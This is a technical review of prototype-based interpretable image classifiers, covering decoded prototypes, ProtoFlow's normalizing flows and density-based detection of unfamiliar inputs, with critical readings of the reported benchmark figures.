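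The finished model therefore displays real parts, and the decoder matters only in the first half of training. ProtoPNet also replaces its prototypes, but this method has an advantage. The encoder keeps learning after the replacement, and because the model re-encodes the frozen pictures each time, each prototype remains the encoding of its source picture.

The task in ColorMNIST+ is to add two coloured digits shown in an image. The model got 99.2% of the concepts and 99.7% of the sums right, compared with 99.2% and 99.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. On CelebA, it did somewhat worse than the bottleneck model, scoring 78.5% against 81.3% on concepts and 83.0% against 84.0% on the final task.

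To test whether people could repair the model, Colamonaco and colleagues mislabeled 30% of the 3s as "1" and 30% of the 4s as "8" in the training data. Some prototypes then paired a picture of one digit with the name of another. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test data from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their names raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. These mistakes were easy to see because anyone can tell a 3 from a 1, but a wrong entry for a concept like "pointy nose" would be harder to spot.

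Correcting one prediction can also fix others. If a user rejects a concept, the model can rule out every prototype that has it, which changes its predictions for the other concepts too. This worked better than correcting each concept separately on ColorMNIST+ and on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, but not on CelebA, where the concepts are less closely related.

The method needs concept labels for training and a way to cut out the parts. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could supply the labels, and they used a pretrained segmentation model for one dataset. In the bird experiments, the decoder reconstructed encodings from a separately trained image network instead of drawing pictures, so those results don't show whether decoded pictures of birds would be legible.

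### Blur and invented detail

Gautam and colleagues defend the blur in ProtoVAE's pictures, arguing that a blurred picture shows the true mean of a group, whereas a sharp training image shows only one case. The pictures were sharper with 20 prototypes per class than with three, as one would expect if each prototype then represented a smaller, more uniform group. But giving the reconstruction error more weight also sharpened them, so some of the blur comes from how the training loss was weighted.

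They also observe that decoded faces have blurred backgrounds but crisp hair and skin, and they describe the blurred features as less important. The blur doesn't establish that these features matter less to the classifier. The decoder blurs whatever differs among the images around a latent point, and it learns this from the reconstruction error, not from the linear layer that makes the decision. A feature that the classifier ignores can therefore be sharp. In SVHN, many photographs contain neighbouring digits, but ProtoVAE's prototypes show only the central one. The network may have learned to ignore the neighbouring digits, or the decoder may have averaged them out.

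One way to check a decoded prototype is to encode the image and see whether it returns to the prototype's position in latent space. The loss of a variational autoencoder rewards the opposite round trip, from image to latent point and back. The losses of ProtoVAE and ProtoGMVAE do not require a decoded prototype to return to its own position. Colamonaco and colleagues avoid this problem by using the decoded image itself as the prototype, and an exactly invertible network does not have the problem.

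Diffusion models can remove the blur. They learn to clean up images with added noise, and they generate a new image by starting from pure noise and cleaning it step by step. *Patronus* (Weng, Feragen and Bigdeli, 2025) attaches 100 part prototypes to such a model. A small encoder uses ProtoPNet's formula to score an image against each prototype. The 100 scores guide the diffusion model as it generates an image, and the prototypes are not used for classification.

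To show a prototype, Weng and colleagues take an image's prototype scores, raise the score for that prototype to the highest plausible value, generate a new image from the new scores, and cut out the patch that best matches the prototype. On faces, they found prototypes for smiles, curly hair and white collars.

A diffusion model can mislead viewers because it fills in undetermined details sharply, whereas a variational autoencoder blurs them, which at least shows that they are undetermined. To identify the filled-in details, Weng and colleagues propose keeping the scores fixed and generating several images from different noise. Whatever changes between the images did not come from the prototypes.

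When the researchers raised the score of a hair-colour prototype, the smile in the generated image disappeared as well. They interpreted this as a correlation the model had learned from its training data, and finding such correlations is one purpose of the method. But the image alone doesn't show whether the prototype responds to both features or the generator added the second change because the two features usually occur together.

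In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) test the effect of prototypes more directly. They learned 1,000 visual prototypes and used them to predict activity in the human visual cortex. They also trained a diffusion model, from scratch to limit outside biases, to rebuild each image from a map of where each prototype is active. Switching off the prototypes most associated with face-selective areas removed faces from the rebuilt images and left most of the rest intact. Strengthening those prototypes added features resembling eyes and mouths to ordinary objects, and moving the prototypes within the map moved the faces.

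They also tested randomly chosen prototypes as a control, which the other studies of decoded prototypes could do too. Strengthening the face prototypes raised the predicted response of face-selective areas by 81%, compared with 24% for the random ones. Both figures come from their own model, not from brain measurements, and the random prototypes also had a noticeable effect. Still, the gap is good evidence that the face prototypes have a specific effect.

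### Generated pictures that don't decode a prototype

In the designs above, the generator takes the prototype or its score as an input. *Prototype-Guided Diffusion* (2025) also belongs in this group, since its prototypes train together with the diffusion model and guide it. Other work combines prototypes and diffusion models without this link. For example, *Diffusion Mental Averages* (2026) extracts a sharp "average" image of a concept from an already trained diffusion model. The image may show what the model represents as typical, but it is not used to make any decision.

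Dey and Saikia (2026), in *Explainability in Generative Medical Diffusion Models*, generate breast scans with a diffusion model, then use three prototype networks, including ProtoPNet, to match parts of the finished scans to real training scans. They report a "faithfulness score" of 0.1534 for the best of the three networks and 0.0965 for ProtoPNet, and conclude that the matches explain how the diffusion model produces its images.

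The score doesn't support that conclusion. For each prototype, it multiplies a share of influence by the correlation between the prototype and the matching region of the image, then averages the products over all m prototypes. The shares come from the prototype network's similarity scores, so the formula uses no information about how the diffusion model computed the image. A generated scan can resemble a training scan that had no particular influence on it. Because the shares add up to 1, the score also can't exceed 1/m. By the printed formula, a score of 0.1534 is possible only with six or fewer prototypes, and a network with more would score lower than that even if every match were perfect.

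## Prototypes in an exactly invertible network

A trained decoder only approximates the mapping from latent space back to images, so oddities in a decoded prototype may come from the prototype or from the decoder. A normalizing flow removes this ambiguity because it needs no separate decoder. Its encoder consists entirely of reversible steps, so running it backwards turns a latent point into an image.

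### How a normalizing flow works

*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) defines a flow as an invertible, differentiable map between the data and a latent space with a simple distribution, usually a bell curve. Such a map can't reduce the number of dimensions, so a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, which consists of 3,072 numbers, has a latent point of 3,072 numbers too.

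Flows are built from many small steps, and a common one is the affine coupling layer. It splits its input into two halves, copies the first half unchanged, and feeds it to an ordinary neural network that outputs a scale s and a shift t for the second half. Suppose the input is (3, 4) and the network outputs s = 2 and t = 1 when given the 3. The layer returns (3, 2×4 + 1) = (3, 9). The inverse computes the same s and t from the unchanged 3 and recovers (9 − 1)/2 = 4. The neural network never has to be inverted, so it can be arbitrarily complicated. Other steps mix the numbers between coupling layers, so that all of them eventually change.

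A flow f also gives a density for each input, through the change-of-variables formula:

p(x) = p_latent(f(x)) × |det ∂f/∂x|

The last factor is the amount by which f stretches the space around x. In one dimension it is the slope of f. The formula holds because a small interval must contain the same probability before and after the map. If f shrinks an interval around x to a tenth of its width, the data density at x is a tenth of the latent density at f(x).

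On the line from the earlier sections, suppose f leaves every position up to 3 unchanged, shrinks the stretch from 3 to 7 to a tenth of its length, and moves everything beyond 7 left by 3.6 to close the gap. (A real flow would round off the corners.) Class A is now at 0, 1, 2, 4.4 and 5.4, and class B is at 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Each class has one latent bell curve centred on 3.2, with a spread of 2 for class A and 0.1 for class B.

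| Data position | Latent position | Slope | Latent height, A | Data density, A | Data density, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.109 | 0.109 | almost 0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.020 | 0.399 |
| 8.5 | 4.9 | 1 | 0.139 | 0.139 | almost 0 |

Class A's single curve in latent space has become two humps in the data. All eight examples are now on the correct side with one prototype per class, whereas previously class A needed a second centre. Papamakarios and colleagues show more generally that, under mild conditions, a flow can turn one simple curve into any distribution.

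In this example, the centre of class A's curve is a very poor picture of class A, even though the inverse is exact. The centre, 3.2, maps back to position 5, where the middle class B example is, and the network would assign it to class B with a probability of 95%. The inverse is also exact for samples from the same curve, but 92% of them land outside the stretch from 3 to 7.

### ProtoFlow

ProtoFlow, by Carmichael and colleagues, models each class as a mixture of ten Gaussians in the latent space of a normalizing flow. Each Gaussian is a prototype for a whole image. It has its own centre and a learned spread in every dimension, whereas the Gaussians in MGProto have a fixed width.

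Like MGProto, ProtoFlow classifies with Bayes' rule, but it compares the classes at a single latent point that encodes the whole image. The stretching factor cancels because it is the same for every class. In the example, class B is 20 times as dense as class A at position 5, whether one compares latent or data densities.

ProtoFlow shows a prototype by taking any point from the prototype's distribution and running the flow backwards. It can display the centre or as many samples as the viewer wants, without looking up a training image.

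The training loss adds several terms to the classification error.

- The consistency loss uses two randomly altered copies of a training image. It is large when one copy has a low density under the class that the network predicts for the other.
- The diversity loss rewards a class's curves for being far apart.
- A density term rewards a high density for each image under its correct class. The main formula leaves it out, but the supplement explains that all the main results include it.

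The diversity loss starts from the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical curves and approaches 1 as they stop overlapping. In thousands of dimensions it is nearly always 1. For example, two curves that are only half a standard deviation apart in each of 3,072 dimensions have an overlap of about 2 × 10⁻⁴², so moving them slightly doesn't measurably change the distance and provides no training signal. Carmichael and colleagues therefore take the d-th root of the overlap, where d is the number of dimensions. This reduces the distance in the example to 0.03, so it can still increase as the curves move apart.

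ProtoFlow can encode an image and recover it exactly, but if it decodes a latent point, such as a prototype's centre, and encodes the resulting image, it will generally get a different point. This is because its flow, DenseFlow (Grcić, Grubišić and Šegvić, 2021, *Densely connected normalizing flows*), appends random noise to the intermediate results to make the model more expressive. The inverse drops the noise, so each latent point decodes to one image, but fresh noise can send the same image to different latent points. ProtoFlow also has only a lower bound on the density, which it estimates at test time by averaging over 100 draws of the noise.

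### Accuracy and density

Carmichael and colleagues report density in bits per dimension, the number of bits the model would need to encode each colour value of a test image. Lower is better, and storing the raw values takes 8 bits. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a network gives its answers and the share of those answers that are correct.

| Data | Image size | Accuracy | Bits per dimension | Calibration error |
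|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 28×28 | 99.36% | 0.535 | 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 32×32 | 91.54% | 3.95 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 32×32 | 69.80% | 5.03 | 0.292 |
| Flowers-102, 102 kinds of flower | 64×64 | 59.80% | 13.5 | 0.141 |
| Oxford Pets, breeds of cats and dogs | 64×64 | 53.58% | 4.89 | 0.459 |

ProtoFlow's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was narrowly the best reported for a flow that both classifies and models the data. An earlier flow, IB-INN, reached 91.28% when its settings favoured classification almost exclusively, but its density then worsened to 17.3 bits per dimension. Another flow had a better density than ProtoFlow, at 3.53 bits, but an accuracy of only 84.00%. A large vision transformer, which models no density and has no prototypes, reaches 99.5%.

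ProtoFlow also trades classification accuracy against density modelling. DenseFlow, trained without classes, needs 2.98 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, almost one bit less than ProtoFlow. In a test of 11 training epochs, ProtoFlow's accuracy was 69.7% with the classification error alone and 59.7% with all the other terms added, while the bits per dimension fell from 34.2 to 8.6. These networks were far from fully trained, so the test shows the direction of the trade-off but not its final size.

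ProtoFlow's 13.5 bits per colour value on Flowers-102 is worse than the 8 bits needed to treat every value as equally likely. Carmichael and colleagues had trouble with overfitting on the flowers and the pets, and what ProtoFlow learned about the training flowers evidently didn't carry over to new ones.

They describe the calibration error as relatively low, which is hard to accept for the last dataset. If the calibration error there comes entirely from overconfidence, ProtoFlow's average confidence was 99.5%, but its predictions were right 54% of the time. Extreme probabilities are expected when a density is the product of thousands of factors. If one class's factor for an image is 1% higher than another's in each of 3,072 dimensions, its density is about 19 trillion times higher.

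Low resolution also limits ProtoFlow, because the available pretrained DenseFlow models accept at most 64 by 64 pixels. On cropped bird photographs of that size, ProtoFlow's accuracy was 50.58%, compared with 76.42% for a ProtoPNet given 224 by 224 pixels. The comparison is weak evidence about the two designs, because ProtoPNet had about 12 times as many pixels and details such as a bird's beak are hard to make out at 64 by 64.

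It's also unclear how well the approach would scale. IB-INN had reported accuracies between 67% and 76% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, depending on how heavily classification was weighted. When Carmichael and colleagues reran seven settings, four had accuracies below 1%, and the only one that came close to its published figure cannot generate images.

### The conflicting baselines for ProtoPNet

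ProtoFlow's advantage over other prototype networks depends on whose numbers one uses. On CIFAR-10, Carmichael and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 84.9%, which puts ProtoFlow 6.6 points ahead. Blanchard and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 67.8%, which widens the gap to 23.7 points.

The two figures come from overlapping groups of researchers. The lower one is from the ProtoVAE study by Gautam and colleagues. The higher one is from *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023), which introduces KMEx, a method that adds prototypes to a trained network.

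| Study | Encoder | Prototypes per class | Encoder without prototypes | ProtoPNet | ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoVAE, 2022 | Four convolution layers | 10 | 83.9% | 67.8% | 84.6% |
| KMEx, 2023 | ResNet34 | 5 | 85.6% | 84.9% | 83.0% |

The ranking of the two prototype networks reverses. In the 2022 study, Gautam and colleagues attributed ProtoPNet's poor result to its use of training images as prototypes, arguing that few of these images represent a class well. But the 2023 version also takes its prototypes from the training data and comes within a point of the encoder without prototypes. Something else in the 2022 setup, perhaps the small encoder or the training settings, must account for much of the gap.

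The comparison in the ProtoFlow paper mixes the two studies, taking ProtoPNet's 84.9% from the second and ProtoVAE's 84.6% from the first. ProtoFlow also started from a flow pretrained on ImageNet and averaged its predictions over five altered copies of each test image. A difference of several points between papers may therefore have nothing to do with the prototypes, though this doesn't make the 91.54% wrong.

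### Most of the prototypes are idle

Carmichael and colleagues remove prototypes whose mixture weight falls below a threshold that an automatic rule chooses.

| Data | Prototypes removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.0% | 99.39% | 96.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 91.54% | 91.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.9% | 69.80% | 69.63% |

On CIFAR-100, the network keeps 101 of its 1,000 prototypes, or about one per class, and loses 0.17 points, while the density is practically unchanged. On MNIST, however, the error rate rises sixfold and the code length in bits doubles, so the network needed some of the removed digit prototypes.

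Carmichael and colleagues also find the most likely prototype for each image and score how evenly the images are spread over the prototypes, from 0 (all on one) to 1 (perfectly even). If each class used only one of its ten prototypes, the score would be log 10/log 100 = 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and log 100/log 1000 = 0.667 on CIFAR-100. The reported scores, 0.503 and 0.666, are so close to these values that almost every image of a class must have gone to the same prototype, which suggests that the other nine were hardly used.

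The KMEx study calls a prototype "ghosted" if it is not the best match for any training image. It found that 16.5% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were ghosted on CIFAR-10 and 61.0% on MNIST. Gautam and colleagues argue that ghosted prototypes give users a false impression of what the network needs.

ProtoFlow's diversity loss doesn't prevent this, because it favors curves that are far apart whether or not any image is near them. The deeper cause may be the flow itself. As the example on the line showed, a flexible enough flow can gather a class with two clumps under a single curve, which leaves no images for the second. The flow's mapping then encodes the variety within the class, so a user can't see that variety by counting prototypes.

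### The centre and the samples

The consistency loss changes what the prototypes look like. Carmichael and colleagues trained ProtoFlow on CIFAR-10 with and without it, keeping all other settings the same, and compared the image of each prototype's centre with images of random samples from its distribution.

| | Centre | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| With the consistency loss | Fairly clear object | Noise |
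| Without it | Blurred and uninformative | Recognisable, varied images of the class |

A viewer would prefer the first network's centres but the second network's samples. Both sets of pictures come from the same inverse, so decoder error can't explain why the preference changes.

Part of the explanation is that samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie far from its centre, as noted earlier (about 55 units here, if the spread is 1). The flow may never have encoded a real image near the centre, so training doesn't require the centre to decode to a realistic image. The second network's blurred centres are no more surprising than class A's centre on the line, which mapped back to a class B example.

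The noisy samples from the first network need a different explanation. Carmichael and colleagues first suspected the widths of the curves, but the widths did not differ significantly between the two networks. They then measured the distance from each encoded image to the nearest prototype centre, and found the images considerably farther away in the network trained with the consistency loss. If the curves put most of their probability where there are no images, samples from them will look like noise.

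Such a network can still classify well, because the correct class's curve only has to be the highest at the points where real images are, even if all the curves are extremely low there.

Carmichael and colleagues conclude that a single point can be badly misleading, and that clear centres surrounded by noise may even be a sign of overfitting. The experiment supports the first claim well. The same problem could also affect networks that show only a prototype's centre, such as ProtoGMVAE, or the training patch nearest to it, such as MGProto. Their latent spaces are much smaller, so the effect may be weaker, but a single picture can't show whether it is present.

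Samples can also mislead, depending on how they are drawn. For the network with the consistency loss, Carmichael and colleagues use truncated sampling, which keeps only points close to the centre and makes the pictures cleaner but less varied. Their main illustration uses a limit of one standard deviation. Even if that limit applies to each dimension separately, fewer than one in 10⁵⁰⁰ samples drawn without truncation would satisfy it. The illustration therefore shows the region around the centre rather than the distribution the network has learned.

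They also suggest that truncation is better used by fixing the limit in advance and checking whether the region inside it produces meaningful images. The answer varies with the data, since images become noisy much closer to the centre on Oxford Pets than on CIFAR-100. Another useful check is to display the real images with the highest density under each class, as Carmichael and colleagues do for the flowers. These images show where real data falls under the class's curves, which the centre and the samples cannot show.

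### What exact inversion adds

Exact inversion solves some of the problems from earlier sections. Two different images can't share a latent point, so the encoder can't confuse them, a fault Carmichael and colleagues criticise in other networks. There is no decoder to blur or invent undetermined details. Apart from the noise in DenseFlow, the class scores are true densities over whole images, so Bayes' rule applies to them.

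Exact invertibility doesn't make a prototype recognisable. Carmichael and colleagues mention a 2022 master's thesis by Peters that also took prototypes from the latent space of a flow. The inverted prototypes looked like noise, and Peters displayed the nearest training images instead. Carmichael and colleagues call some of ProtoFlow's centres "bird/car-adjacent". For one bird prototype, they outline the bird-like figure in the picture and add hand-picked photographs that resemble it.

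The picture also doesn't identify the features that matter. Since a flow can't discard information, a bird prototype has to specify the sky, the branch and the lighting along with the bird. Comparing several samples shows which of these can vary within the prototype. But a feature that stays the same in every sample may be equally common in other classes, and then it contributes nothing to the decision.

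ProtoFlow uses a separate procedure to find the important part of an image. It starts with the average of all training images, pastes in one 4×4-pixel patch from the image to be explained, and computes the density of the result under a prototype. Repeating this for every patch gives a heat map, and ProtoFlow shows the top 5% of pixels as the important part. In one example, the map highlights a bird's beak.

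Carmichael and colleagues state that this is an approximate, post-hoc method, like the patches in ProtoPNet. It treats patches as independent, although the network uses the whole image at once. It also uses the flow to compute the density of a grey average with one sharp square in it, which resembles nothing in the training data. They tested the maps by starting from a random image and restoring the real pixels in order of importance. The density rose much faster than with a random order, so the maps do contain information about the prototypes. Oddly, the random image already had a high density. The guarantee of exactness covers only the whole-image pictures, not the explanation most people would want, such as "because of the beak".

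Later work has used parts of the design for other purposes. *Learning Classwise Untangled Continuums for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Enescu and Sahbi, 2024) also uses one flow to generate and classify images. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* (2025) uses an invertible network to classify galaxies and to produce altered images that explain the classifications. Each altered image should still look like a real galaxy and keep the features that don't affect the decision. This addresses the question of which differences matter, which a prototype's picture leaves open.

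*Fractal Flow* (2025) models the latent space of one flow with a smaller flow, and repeats this to form a hierarchy. It makes the clusters in latent space easier to interpret, but its tests are mostly on small images such as digits and clothing. *DeMixPert* (2026) is closer to ProtoFlow in structure. It also combines an invertible network with Gaussian prototypes, but uses them to predict how cells respond to an intervention. All interventions share the same prototypes, and the network adjusts the prototypes' weights based on the cell's initial state and the intervention. The prototypes mainly model variation between cells, and people don't need to recognise them as images.

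## Recognising unfamiliar inputs from their density

A network trained only on birds will still classify a car as some species of bird. The network can use a data density to reject such an input, because an input with a low density under every class probably resembles none of the prototypes. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution.

Class probabilities alone can't identify unfamiliar inputs. The mixtures fitted to the line earlier, 0.6 N(1, 1) + 0.4 N(8.5, 1) for class A and N(5, 1) for class B, illustrate this.

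| Input | Density for A | Density for B | Sum | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.0001 | 0.239 | 99.9% |
| 7 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.106 | 49% |
| 30 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰² | 8 × 10⁻¹³⁷ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰² | over 99.9% |

At 30, both densities are practically zero. But Bayes' rule uses only their ratio, which is about 10³⁵ to 1 in favour of class A, so the classifier assigns this input to class A with a higher probability than it assigns any training example to either class. The input at 7, by contrast, is familiar but ambiguous. A rule that rejects inputs whose two densities sum to less than 0.1 would accept all eight training examples and the input at 7, and reject the input at 30.

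### The rejection rule in MGProto

Wang and colleagues use the same rule in MGProto, which adds up the class scores and leaves an image unclassified if the total is below a threshold. The total measures how well the best patches match the prototypes, since the class scores aren't true densities over images.

In one example, a network trained on birds accepts a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow with class scores totalling 2.429 and rejects one of a keeshond, a breed of dog, with scores totalling 1.503. The sparrow's own class contributes 0.891 and the dog's best-matching species only 0.057, so most of each total comes from small contributions by the many other species. The highest class score alone would have separated these two images more clearly than the sum does.

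Wang and colleagues measure detection with FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold is set to let through 95% of familiar test images. A lower score is better. They compare MGProto with PIP-Net, an earlier part-prototype network whose prototypes are not distributions.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | PIP-Net | MGProto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cars | 1.1% | 0.05% |
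| Birds | Pets | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| Cars | Birds | 7.8% | 3.2% |
| Cars | Pets | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| Pets | Birds | 12.9% | 8.0% |
| Pets | Cars | 0.9% | 0.08% |

MGProto does better on all six pairs, but these are fairly easy tests. People who use a bird classifier are more likely to give it an image of a bird species missing from the training data than an image of a car, and none of the pairs covers missing species.

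Wang and colleagues also trained MGProto on CIFAR-10 and compared it with specialised detection methods on five other datasets. The table shows FPR95 for MGProto, GEM (which models each class with a single Gaussian) and NCA (which has the lowest average FPR95).

| Unfamiliar images | MGProto | GEM | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | 28.56% | 37.41% | 14.33% |
| Places365, scenes | 39.40% | 38.40% | 26.73% |
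| LSUN, scenes | 10.74% | 10.81% | 19.28% |
| iSUN, scenes | 28.20% | 12.36% | 29.88% |
| Textures | 12.26% | 28.88% | 17.03% |
| Average | 23.83% | 25.57% | 21.45% |

MGProto is competitive with methods designed only for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It outperforms GEM by only 1.7 points on average, and GEM is far better on iSUN. Wang and colleagues write that MGProto greatly outperforms GEM because a mixture describes each class more accurately, but the comparison is weak evidence that several prototypes per class help.

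### Mixture prototypes for finding anomalies

In anomaly detection, the familiar class is "normal", such as undamaged products or healthy scans. Normal images can come in several types, and fitting a single bell curve to all of them may cause a rare type to be classed as an anomaly. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes normal images with 32 Gaussian prototypes. Its method, MPFM, works in four steps.

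1. A ResNet-18 encoder turns each image into a list of features.
2. The k-means algorithm clusters the features of the normal images, and the cluster centres become the starting positions of the prototypes.
3. A second network learns velocities that carry the features of normal images towards the mixture of prototypes. This technique is called flow matching.
4. The anomaly score combines the negative logarithm of the density under the mixture with three other scores, which look at local regions, the difference from the most probable prototype, and general normality.

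Training also uses one or ten known anomalies, so the results don't test the density alone. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal image. With ten known anomalies, AUROC ranged from 0.962 to 0.999 on nine industrial and medical datasets, and with one it ranged from 0.847 to 0.944.

Removing the density score from MPFM lowered AUROC from 0.992 to 0.945 on AITEX, a set of fabric images, and from 0.965 to 0.949 on Hyper-Kvasir, a set of endoscopy images. The density helps, but the other three scores do well without it. When all ten known anomalies came from a single category, AUROC on AITEX was only 0.816, so MPFM is evidently much better at finding kinds of defect it has already seen.

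### When unfamiliar images have a higher density

The main objection to these rules is that a density model can assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one dataset and measured the density it assigned to images from another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

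| Trained on | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs of animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST, clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, digits) |

The first gap adds up to about 3,300 bits across the 3,072 colour values in an image. A threshold that rejects low densities would reject the animals and vehicles before the house numbers. Images of a single uniform colour received even higher densities, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The researchers found the same failure in a variational autoencoder and in PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel, and averaging five separately trained flows didn't help. A flow trained on house numbers, however, correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density than house numbers.

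A separate density for each class does not always enable a model to recognise unfamiliar inputs, even though each class's density should fall towards the border with the next. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested flows that have one latent Gaussian per class and are close relatives of ProtoFlow. They blended pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes, pixel by pixel. The blends had a slightly higher average density than the real photographs, and all of them passed a threshold that rejected 21.4% of real test photographs. But on MNIST, all the blends passed for only 0.5% of the pairs.

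An attacker can also use the blends to move from one class to another. In one attack, Fetaya and colleagues started from a real image of the wrong class and moved it towards the target image while keeping the wrong label and a density above the threshold. The attack always succeeded on CIFAR-10 and never on MNIST.

Fetaya and colleagues trace the failure to the class having little effect on the density. With ten classes, a lead of about 20 bits over every other class is enough for a probability of 99.999%, but encoding the whole image takes about 10,800 bits. A photograph therefore has almost the same density under the wrong class as under the right one. When they put CIFAR-10 photographs behind MNIST digits, the flow still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends of these images again had high densities. However, *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (2021) reports that a different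 kind of generative model gives blended images a lower density than real ones.

Carmichael and colleagues found a related problem in ProtoFlow, which assigned high density to random images. Fetaya and colleagues' flows easily rejected random images, but the two studies measured different things. Carmichael and colleagues used the latent density under a prototype and left out the stretching factor. That factor cancels when we compare classes for the same image, but not when we compare different images.

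Including the stretching factor may help with random pixels, but it can make other cases worse. In the 2018 experiment, the house numbers had a slightly lower latent density than the CIFAR-10 photographs, as they should, but the stretching factor reversed the order.

### Less varied data inside more varied data

One explanation is that house numbers vary less than the photographs and have a similar average colour. The line shows this effect when a single bell curve with mean 4 and variance 14 models class A. The five class A examples have densities between 0.044 and 0.092, while the three class B examples, which the model never saw, have densities between 0.092 and 0.107. The class B densities are higher because those examples are less spread out and lie near the curve's peak.

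Nalisnick and colleagues derive an approximation for two datasets with the same mean. In one dimension it is

average log density of new data − average log density of training data ≈ ½ × c × (v_new − v_train)

where c is the curvature of the log density at the mean, and v_new and v_train are the variances around it. For the bell curve on the line, c is −1/14. Class B's average squared distance from 4 is 1.67, so the difference is ½ × (−1/14) × (1.67 − 14) = 0.44 in favour of class B. SVHN's variance is smaller than CIFAR-10's in all three colour channels, so the formula predicts a higher density for SVHN. It also predicts that making images greyer raises their density, and an experiment confirmed this.

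The derivation for images covers only flows whose stretching factor is the same everywhere, but ordinary flows fail too. It also can't explain why a flexible model doesn't learn a better shape. On the line, the two-part mixture has a trough at 5, where its density is only 0.0004.

### Typical sets

Another explanation is that a high density doesn't mean that a model often generates such inputs. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything like a house number, even though it gave house numbers a high density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes checking whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, which contains the inputs whose negative log density is close to its average. For a high-dimensional bell curve, this set is the thin shell far from the centre where most samples lie.

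One test compares the average negative log density of a batch of inputs with the average for the training data. It rejects the batch if the difference is too large in either direction, so inputs can be too probable as well as too improbable. If a prototype is a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the log density at its centre is 1,536 above the average for its samples, so an image encoded exactly at the centre would fail the test.

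With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly rejecting about 1% of familiar batches. The test can't work if familiar and unfamiliar images have the same range of densities, as happened with a flow trained on celebrity faces and tested on CIFAR-10. Needing batches is also a serious limitation, because a prototype network usually has to decide about one image at a time.

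### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the coupling layers inside the flows. These layers often split the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each changed pixel has unchanged neighbours. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.51 and the layer predicts 0.50 from its neighbours. The layer can subtract the prediction and multiply the remaining 0.01 by 50, which gives 0.5. Multiplying by 50 adds ln 50 = 3.9 to the log density, while moving from 0 to 0.5 under a standard bell curve lowers it by only 0.125. If the pixel were 0.80, the same step would give 15, and moving from 0 to 15 would lower the log density by 112.5.

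A flow can therefore give a high density to any image whose pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours, whatever the image shows. Images of house numbers and plain backgrounds, for example, contain large areas of similar colour. Flows trained only on clothing predicted the pixels of handwritten digits well, and the outlines of the digits remained visible in latent space.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried to block this shortcut by changing which pixels each layer could use and, separately, by forcing the information in each layer through a narrow bottleneck. With a bottleneck, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a lower density than clothing, but a flow trained on celebrity faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces. They also describe earlier remedies that correct an image's density for its complexity or compare it with the density under a separate model of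 backgrounds.

Flows can separate two datasets if training explicitly lowers the density of one of them, but this requires examples of the unfamiliar data. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly lower the density of unfamiliar inputs. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that, for any bounded density, another one exists that has the same values at every training example and is as high as we like at any finite set of other inputs. On the line, we could add a narrow spike at 30 to class A's density and take the probability from the gaps between the examples. The new density would fit the training data exactly as well, so whether a model rejects the input at 30 depends on its design.

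### Densities over learned features

MGProto and MPFM avoid some of these problems because they model features instead of pixels. An encoder trained to recognise objects can discard much of the fine detail that dominates a pixel density, so the score can depend more on differences between objects. MGProto's Gaussians also have a fixed width and no stretching factor, so its score depends only on distances from the prototypes.

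Kirichenko and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained the same kind of flow on pixels and on features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The flows trained on pixels assigned the highest density to images of house numbers, whichever dataset they were trained on, whereas the flows trained on features always assigned the highest average density to the dataset they were trained on. The features had 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the pixel data, so lower dimensionality alone is unlikely to explain the improvement.

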